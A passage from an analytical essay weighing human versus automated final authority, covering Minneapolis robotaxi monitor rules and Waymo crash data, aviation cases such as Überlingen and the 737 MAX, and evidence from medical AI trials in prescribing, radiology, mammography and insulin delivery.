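The Minneapolis City Council passed the autonomous rideshare rules on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey explained his veto on television the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). On 15 October, seven members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed. Supporters promised to try again (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*).

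Much of the argument was about jobs. Supporters said robotaxis could put thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers out of work, and council member Jamal Osman complained that the fares would go to Silicon Valley instead of local shops and landlords. Supporters also made a safety argument, described in MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Minnesota has no specific rules for driverless cars, and its traffic laws generally assume a driver who can take responsibility after a crash. Supporters argued that a monitor would provide basic protection while the council worked on fuller rules.

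Waymo called the ordinance a "de facto ban". Frey's office called it "a back door ban" that would invite the state to overrule the city, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Defenders argued that robotaxis crash less, serve people who cannot drive, and do not turn away disabled passengers as some human drivers do.

The safety argument for requiring a paid monitor depends on how safe the cars are, but the employment argument does not, because the monitor has a job whether or not they ever prevent a crash.

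### Boston, and driverless trucks

Boston councillors proposed a similar ordinance in 2025. It would have kept self-driving cars off the streets until the city had studied the effect on drivers' jobs, and then required a human operator in each car, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). A city official said Waymo had not shown it could handle streets as complex as Boston's, according to GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025). A Waymo spokesman replied that Boston would be banning driverless cars "based entirely on vibes", as Claims Journal (2025) reports. The proposal still needed work that October. In Minnesota, a bill stalled in March 2026 that would have required a human operator while the state developed its policy, according to KAXE's *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House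 committee* (2026).

Bills requiring human drivers in trucks have had more success in legislatures, but governors have tended to veto them. California's legislature passed a bill in 2023 requiring safety drivers in heavy automated trucks for at least five years, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). He vetoed another in 2024. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025 after the state's House had passed it 55 to 9, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*.

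California then moved the other way, lifting its ban on heavy driverless vehicles in April 2026. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to operate commercially. Each test phase requires at least 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles and 50,000 for light ones. Lockridge's *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (2026) reports that by August, Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies with permits to test heavy trucks, and the Teamsters union was suing over the rules. Unions have had more success elsewhere, blocking bills favourable to driverless vehicles in at least eight states in the first months of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless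 Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026).

California thus lets a company stop using safety drivers after a testing stage, while Minneapolis would have required them indefinitely. But meeting the mileage minimums is weak evidence of safety by itself. City drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have only about two in 500,000 miles and 0.2 in 50,000. A company's vehicles could complete 50,000 miles without a crash and still crash much more often than a human driver would. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the written safety case that California also requires.

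### The Insurance Institute's study

The best independent comparison of driverless cars with people is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American car insurers. It compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

Deciding what counts as a crash was difficult because federal rules then required self-driving car companies to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while human drivers report far less. About half of all crashes in the United States, and about a third of those that injure someone, are not reported to the police.

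The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They dropped those that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, along with two that had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the vehicle's expensive sensors and company branding. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, or 22%.

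Waymo accounted for 89 of these, including 64 with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars covered about 50 million miles with that seat empty. For human drivers, the researchers used police records of some 900,000 crash involvements over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. They left out motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
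|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference is 60% to 75% lower. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, with an interval of 68% to 89%. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than people did, although this figure is based on two crashes.

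Austin contributes almost nothing, because an average human driver would also have had about two crashes over the same distance. San Francisco matters more, but with 25 crashes, random variation alone means the true difference could be anywhere from about 4% to 56%. The San Francisco analysis also compares Waymo's cars, which mostly stayed in the city, with human drivers across a region that includes Oakland.

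Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, where people crash most often, but this barely affects the total. Human drivers covering the same miles in each city would have had about 192 crashes in total, based on each city's human crash rate. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

The result depends much more on how the researchers read the accounts. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported incidents in the final sample. Counting all of them would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers confidently judged reportable would give 0.5, which is 88% below the human rate. Waymo would be no safer than human drivers only if more than half of the 372 were crashes that an ordinary driver would report. Teoh and colleagues put that share at 17%, including the doubtful cases, so they would have to be badly wrong for the finding to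 reverse. However, Waymo wrote the accounts, and many had parts blacked out.

Driverless cars' injury figure looks better partly because nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody in it, which left fewer people to hurt. Someone who cares about total injuries may count this as a benefit, unless empty cars add enough traffic to cancel it. The roads also differed, even with motorways excluded. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and the researchers had no mileage data by speed limit to correct for this.

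### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers have published larger estimates of the benefit. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million driverless miles, they reported 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The company's public safety page, which covered 127 million miles by September 2025, showed a reduction of about 90% in serious-injury crashes.

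These are a company's figures about its own product, but the independent study used a different method and found something similar for injuries. Insurance claims provide another check because they depend on who was liable. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with human-driven cars. All of these results depend on Waymo reporting its mileage correctly.

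### What moving the miles to people would cost

Suppose a monitor rule ends a driverless service, and human drivers take over 100 million miles of its trips. At the rates in the Institute's study:

| | Driverless | People | Extra crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes a person would report | 128 | 406 | 278 |
| Crashes with injuries | 28 | 149 | 121 |

Based on the confidence interval alone, the first total ranges from roughly 244 to 305. If the future service resembled San Francisco's rather than the four-city average, the figure would be 84.

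The calculation assumes that the service shuts down. Waymo says the Minneapolis rule would have had that effect, though it has an interest in saying so. A company that pays for both a driver and the equipment to replace one will struggle to compete with ordinary taxis, but it might keep a monitored service running for a while to hold its place in a city.

It also assumes that every mile goes to a human driver of average safety. Some passengers would take a bus or stay at home. If human drivers take over a share *s* of the miles and the rest disappear, then:

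extra crashes = 406*s* − 128

The rule increases crashes only if *s* is above about 32%. Below that, it reduces them by putting fewer cars on the road, which would be an odd reason to support it. The people who take over the driving could also differ from the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A sober professional may be safer, though perhaps not at the end of a twelve-hour shift. The effect of snow in Minneapolis is also unknown, because none of the four cities has similar winters.

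### Whether a monitor would make the car safer

A company might instead accept the rule and put a person in every car. The best test of whether this improves safety would compare crash rates with and without a human monitor on similar roads, but nobody has published one. The Institute's researchers counted 25 police-reportable Waymo crashes under supervision, but Waymo does not release its supervised mileage, so no one outside the company can work out the crash rate.

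Their data offer slight evidence that a human monitor helps. Across all companies, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 1 of 41 reportable crashes with a driver on board, compared with 11 of 64 for Waymo's cars with nobody at the wheel. Drivers may have prevented some such crashes by braking in time. However, the two groups covered different mixes of companies and roads, and shares of crashes don't show how often each group crashed.

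The same data show that a monitor would have limited benefit. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 driverless crashes. The car was standing still in 28 of the 64. A monitor who prevented all ten would reduce crashes by about 20 per 100 million miles. An alert driver might also avoid some crashes caused by other people's mistakes, but few monitors would stay alert enough to catch even the car's own mistakes, as the Tempe crash showed.

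A council that wanted fewer crashes would have to weigh that gain of 20 against a loss of 278 if the service closed. If *p* is the probability that the rule ends the service, the expected change in crashes is 278*p* − 20(1 − *p*). Even with perfect monitors, the rule would therefore increase expected crashes if *p* were above about 7%.

### What the crash rates leave out

Fatal crashes are too rare for 50 million miles of driving to provide much evidence about Waymo's fatal crash rate. Human drivers in the study areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, which works out to 1.1 over Waymo's distance. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Waymo would have needed around 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show at the usual confidence level that its cars did better. It did not get that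 far without one. In January 2025, just after the study period, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The Waymo was not at fault, but a fair comparison has to count the crash because the human figures also include crashes in which the driver was stationary.

Some failures hardly appear in crash statistics. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars blocked streets until the company suspended service. Waymo issued a software recall that month because its cars had passed stopped school buses, and it later recalled its whole American fleet over a fault in how the cars handled motorway work zones. In 2026, federal investigators opened a case after a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. As with biased lending software, a fault affects the whole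 fleet, but a single recall can correct it in every car.

A person on board would have been most useful during the power cut, because someone who has minutes to move a stranded car does not need quick reflexes or an hour of unbroken attention. California's new rules address the same problem without requiring anyone in the car. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of a closed area within two minutes, and police can cite the company for a moving violation.

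The strongest objection to relaxing the rules generally is that other companies may not match Waymo's safety record. General Motors' Cruise had 41 reportable driverless crashes before it stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. If Cruise's claim of about 5 million driverless miles by then was right, it had around 8 crashes per million miles, twice the human average in the Institute's study and more than three times the rate for people in the San Francisco area, where it mostly drove. Tesla's robotaxis started in Austin in June 2025 with a human monitor in the passenger seat and had several crashes within months, but Tesla has not released the data needed for a proper comparison.

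A city that allowed driverless cars because of Waymo's record could end up with a company like Cruise. It could avoid this by requiring each company to use a human monitor until it had published enough data on mileage and crashes to judge its safety. Most companies do not publish this data now, and the requirement would give them a reason to. The results for cars also do not carry over to trucks, which are heavier, take longer to stop and spend much of their time on motorways, which the Institute left out.

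### The Überlingen collision

Aviation regulators had to decide earlier whether the human or the machine should have final authority, and in one case they decided too late. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet approached each other at the same height over southern Germany, near Überlingen. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. The devices on two aircraft exchange signals, and when a collision is less than a minute away, they tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

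A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone at two stations while technicians had part of his equipment switched off, was late to notice that a Tupolev and a DHL plane were in danger of colliding. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, and the DHL plane's TCAS issued an instruction to descend.

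The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The crew kept descending as the controller had ordered, and the controller, who could not see either aircraft's TCAS instructions, repeated the order. The DHL crew followed their TCAS instruction and descended too. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, many of them schoolchildren. If the Tupolev had climbed, the aircraft would probably have passed each other safely.

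German investigators found that the rules on combining TCAS with a controller's orders were incomplete and partly contradictory, and some of the Tupolev's documents treated the controller as the more important safeguard, so the crew were not being reckless when they followed the controller. A Japanese crew had made the same choice in January 2001 and narrowly missed another airliner. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it clear that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says the opposite. Airbus later developed an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre.

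TCAS works only if both crews follow its instructions, because each instruction depends on the other aircraft doing the reverse. If one crew acts on its own judgement instead, the other crew's correct response can be fatal. Few of the office decisions covered earlier depend on each other in this way. For example, a judge who overrides a risk score does not change what the next defendant's score should be.

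### A fighter that takes control from its pilot

The US Air Force went further in 2014, when it began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that can take control without the pilot's approval. F-16s in working order had often hit the ground because the pilot was disoriented, was concentrating on a target, or had fainted in a hard turn and could not respond to a warning.

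The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It also calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately. When that recovery path comes within a small margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard, and then returns control to the pilot.

The designers deliberately made the system wait that long because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would have switched off anything that kept interfering. Their first requirement was to avoid harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to prevent collisions. A conscious pilot can also override the recovery.

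In 2016, a trainee over Arizona passed out during a turn, and his jet went into a dive while his instructor shouted over the radio to pull up. The jet's automatic recovery system pulled it out of the dive before he had fully regained consciousness. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. That count depends on investigators' judgments about what would have happened without it, but there is little doubt when a pilot is unconscious in a steep dive.

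### The Boeing 737 MAX

Automatic control has also caused fatal crashes while pilots were trying to counteract it. In the Lion Air crash of 2018, software acting on one faulty sensor kept pushing the plane's nose down. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had added the software, called MCAS, so that the MAX would handle like older 737s when its nose was high. MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail, which can overpower a pilot pulling on the controls, and it could do so again each time the pilot corrected it. Boeing expected crews to recognise the problem and respond within seconds, but had left MCAS out of their manual.

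The Lion Air captain countered the MCAS software more than 20 times before the crew lost control. The same aircraft had the same fault a day earlier, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew realise they should cut power to the tail's motor, and they landed safely. The Ethiopian crew cut the power too, but by then their plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

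The systems in these crashes and at Überlingen differed in ways that matter more than whether the person or the machine had the final say. The accidents therefore don't show that either should always have it.

| | TCAS at Überlingen | F-16 ground avoidance | MCAS before its redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information it used | Signals exchanged by both aircraft | Aircraft's own motion and a terrain map | One of two nose-angle sensors |
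| When it acted | A collision was less than a minute away | Almost no time remained to pull up | A sensor reading was high |
| What the person knew | The controller could not see its instructions | An unconscious pilot knew nothing | Other instruments showed the sensor was wrong |
| Cost of acting by mistake | Usually a short climb or descent | An unwanted pull-up | Possible loss of the aircraft |

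The pilots of the MAX had private information in the sense used earlier, because they could tell that the nose was not too high and the software could not detect this, so they needed an override that worked. At Überlingen the machine had the better information. If its alarm had been false, obeying it would normally have changed the plane's height by a few hundred feet, while ignoring it risked a collision.

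Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and can never push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. Regulators let the aircraft fly again once a wrong sensor reading could no longer take control away from the crew. They did not remove the automation or require pilots to approve each movement of the tail.

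Driverless cars should act without human approval in some situations and let people take control in others. A car about to hit someone has only a second or two to react, so it should brake without waiting for a monitor's approval, just as the F-16 pulls up without the pilot's approval. When a car has stopped across a fire station's exit, everyone on the street can see that it is in the wrong place, and emergency crews need a quick way to take control of it. This does not require a paid driver in the front seat.

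## Final say in medicine

Doctors usually have more time to decide than a driver about to hit someone, so lawmakers can require a clinician to approve most medical decisions in advance. But patients then have to wait for the clinician, who may replace a model's correct answer with a wrong one.

### Decisions the law reserves for clinicians

Since January 2025, the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* has required health insurers to have a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, make any decision to deny or modify a request for treatment on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must decide each patient's case individually, which fits recent federal guidance for Medicare Advantage plans, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024). In a California State Senate announcement, supporters of the law argued that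 an algorithm does not fully account for a patient's medical history and needs.

The law reserves denials, but not approvals, for clinicians, so their review can prevent wrongful denials but cannot add any. Suppose an insurer's software would deny 100 requests, 20 of them wrongly. A doctor who reviews those 100 may approve some of the 20, and may also mistakenly approve some of the 80 that did not qualify. The insurer bears the cost of those mistakes. This protection depends on the doctor reading the file, since licensed doctors also signed Cigna's batch denials.

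Illinois went further in August 2025 by prohibiting the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, according to *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), from the state regulator IDFPR. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing, record-keeping and similar support, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Illinois Enacts First in the Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy*. The law reserves both the conversation with the patient and the decisions for humans, so a therapist cannot let a chatbot treat someone, even if the therapist approves the transcript afterwards.

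Breast screening programmes required human readers long before modern AI. Many, including Germany's, require two radiologists to interpret each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The second radiologist is meant to catch what the first misses. European guidelines recommend this double reading, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries struggle to sustain it because they lack experienced breast radiologists.

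American state and federal laws also limit prescribing to licensed professionals (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it (ABC News, *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs*, 2025), but Utah has already acted without waiting for Congress.

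### Utah's prescription pilots

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an office that can temporarily waive particular state rules so that companies can test AI (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). In January 2026, the office let the company Doctronic use a chatbot to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about the patient's medical history. It then recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

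In the first phase, a doctor still has to authorise every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. When the chatbot declined to renew and referred a clinical case to doctors, they considered the referral overcautious 31% of the time.

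These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case from the information the chatbot had gathered, so they could not easily tell if it had failed to ask an important question. The 97% figure is also generous because a case needed only one favourable opinion out of two to count. In most of the disputed cases the second doctor disagreed with the first, so some of the apparent errors may have reflected differences in judgement between doctors.

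The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the programme had begun, and called for an immediate suspension. Its chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. He said that blood thinners, which were on the list, become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer. The state has since removed several drugs from the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, but no robust evidence of benefit either. By August the pilot was still in its first phase, so it had not yet tested renewals without a doctor.

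A newer pilot lets Nolla Health's app issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, choosing only from treatments that doctors approved in advance. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The state cannot waive federal law, however, and lawyers disagree about whether such apps need the FDA's permission.

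### How a doctor can lower a model's accuracy

Doctors can make poor decisions even with good advice, because they still have to judge how much weight to give it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 180 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, varying whether they saw a model's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The model was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the model was confident but reduced it when the model was unsure. The clinical history, which the model did not have, did make the radiologists more accurate.

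The radiologists made two mistakes that a little probability makes clear. A radiologist who has already formed an opinion should update it like this:

odds after seeing the AI = odds before × *L*

Here *L* is how many times as likely the AI is to give that output for patients with the disease as for patients without it, among patients whose X-rays look the same to that radiologist.

In an invented example, a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, and would treat if the chance were above 50%. Across all patients, the AI's output is nine times as likely in those with pneumonia as in those without it. If the AI has detected something the radiologist overlooked, *L* is 9, so the odds become 9 to 4 and the chance rises to 69%. A radiologist who trusts the AI too little might multiply the odds by only 3, arrive at 43% and leave the patient untreated.

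Now suppose the AI has reacted to the same shadow that already worried the radiologist. Its output then adds little, so *L* might be 2 and the correct chance 33%. A radiologist who overlooks this overlap still multiplies the odds by 9, arrives at 69% and treats a patient who probably doesn't need it. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists make both mistakes. They concluded that, unless someone can correct these habits, a hospital should usually give each case to either the radiologist or the AI, not both.

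Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a larger loss in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, half with access to GPT-4 and half with only their usual reference sources. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

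The comparison was not quite fair to the doctors. The researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case with a carefully written prompt, while the doctors had no training in using it and could ask it as much or as little as they liked. Some of the loss therefore came from doctors never asking questions GPT-4 would have answered well, rather than from rejecting its good answers. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and under the break-even rule, doctors have less room to improve on a more accurate model.

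A later trial by the same group had a better result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors made treatment decisions for written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Doctors can thus use the model without making its results worse, though these doctors did not measurably improve them.

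Doctors may also follow a model when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, which is when a safeguard is needed, they were right about 45% of the time and inexperienced radiologists about 20%.

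### Trials with real patients

Tests on written cases overstate how well a model would do with patients, because somebody has already questioned the patient and written down the relevant facts. Trials in clinics are a better guide, but few let a model treat patients alone, partly because of the rules requiring a human decision, which such trials would help to evaluate.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest studies, covered 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on an OpenAI model that checked their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician made every decision. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The two groups of patients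 did not clearly differ in whether they reported feeling better. OpenAI helped run the study. The study shows that the tool helped clinicians, but because it had no model-only group, it can't show whether they made better decisions than the model would have made alone.

Screening images make the comparison easier, because researchers can run software on the same pictures that radiologists read.

### The Swedish mammography trial

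*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the strongest trial of AI in screening, which took place in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

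In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the lower-risk images, about 90% of the total, and two read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. This works out to an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer. The measured reduction in the interim results was 44%.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
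|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether reading fewer images by eye would miss more cancers. Missed cancers would appear as interval cancers, which women or their doctors discover between screenings. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support narrowly met this standard.

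Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced before the next screening. Some would have grown and become harder to treat, so finding them early helps, but others might never have harmed the woman, and finding those leads to needless treatment. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis, so it cannot show how many of the extra cancers were worth finding early.

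The result is strong evidence against a rule that two people must read every mammogram. Under such a rule, these radiologists would have done nearly twice as much reading and found fewer cancers. But a radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial does not show that AI should read mammograms alone.

Studies of ordinary practice found similar results, though without random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after AI took over some of the reading, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, two radiologists remained responsible for each case, and detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

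An earlier Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to removing the human reader. It compared several ways of reading the same women's mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer, a small enough drop to count as no worse under the trial's criteria. Radiologists still discussed the images the AI flagged before recalling anyone. The same review concludes that the evidence does not yet support replacing the radiologist.

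A Spanish trial of 31,301 women, published in 2026, tested whether software could dismiss low-risk breast images without human review. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the software labelled 19,917 examinations normal and sent the other 11,384 to two radiologists, which cut the number of readings by 63.6%. This approach also found more cancers than standard reading, as AuntMinnie reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Two radiologists had also read every woman's images in the usual way, so the researchers could check what the software dismissed without putting anyone at risk.

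Under the Spanish arrangement, the software can clear a woman without human review, but only people can decide to call her back. California's insurance law is similar in that it requires a clinician only for decisions that restrict care. In screening, though, a mistake in an unreviewed decision can let a cancer grow, so the software needs a very low error rate on the images it clears.

### Automated insulin delivery

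People with type 1 diabetes already let a device make safety-critical decisions all day. Their bodies produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin can cause a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, and too much can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death.

An automated insulin delivery system has a sensor under the skin that estimates glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm that predicts where the level is heading, and a pump that raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin. The system makes up to 288 decisions a day, many while the user is asleep. Most systems are hybrids, in which the user still enters meals because insulin works too slowly for the algorithm to compensate for a meal that was not entered.

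*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) compared such a system with people who had a pump and a glucose sensor but controlled the insulin themselves. All 168 participants had similar equipment and information, so the main difference was whether the system or the person adjusted the insulin. The share of time that glucose stayed in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and remained at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but one person using the automated system developed the acid build-up after a pump problem.

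Kudva and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*. Among 319 adults who used insulin, time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automation and from 51% to 52% without it. The American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards of care make automated delivery the preferred way to give insulin in type 1 diabetes. Requiring a clinician, or even the patient, to approve each adjustment would take away the treatment the standards recommend.

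The task suits a machine unusually well because the device measures the result of each decision within hours, makes small adjustments and can correct most of them at the next reading. People keep control where they have information the device lacks, by entering meals, announcing exercise or switching the automation off, while clinicians choose the settings and review the records. But the algorithm depends on accurate sensor readings. In November 2025, the manufacturer Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors could give falsely low readings, and reported seven deaths worldwide that might be connected. False readings can also mislead a person choosing a dose by hand, so requiring human approval would not have solved the problem.

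### What the clinician adds

The best argument for giving a clinician the final say is that the facts a model receives may be wrong or incomplete. Utah's chatbot can ask patients about their blood pressure before renewing a drug for it, but Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure it. Utah's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to the patient's health record, since patients forget diagnoses and test results. Better access to records would give the model more of these facts, but not the findings of an examination that nobody has done.

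Patients also struggle to give a model the information it needs. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave about 1,300 people invented medical situations. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Participants who described the situations to the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than those who used a search engine or another method of their choice. Newer models may ask better questions, but a high score on complete written cases is weak evidence of how well a model will help a patient who leaves out the important symptom.

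Models can also fail on patients who differ from those in their training data. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a Michigan hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 or more its developer had reported, and it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. This supports keeping clinicians who examine patients without waiting for an alert, but it is a poor argument for relying on them to audit the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that routine use had not revealed the decline, and doctors likewise missed most of the bias in the algorithm that chose patients for extra care.

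Some medical decisions have no single correct answer. Of two patients with the same small tumour, one may reasonably choose surgery and the other monitoring, depending on how they feel about risk and side effects. Somebody has to explain the options, obtain consent and notice if the treatment goes badly. A clinician can do this without having to approve each prediction a model makes.

### What waiting for a professional costs

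The clearest evidence on delay comes from eye screening. Diabetes can damage the retina without early symptoms, so patients need regular examinations, but many never visit an eye specialist. The FDA has allowed software to make this diagnosis without a specialist since 2018. In the trial behind that decision, which covered 900 people, the software detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

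Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye exam during their ordinary clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist (*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*). Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been screened, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of the patients the AI referred for further care, 64% went to a specialist.

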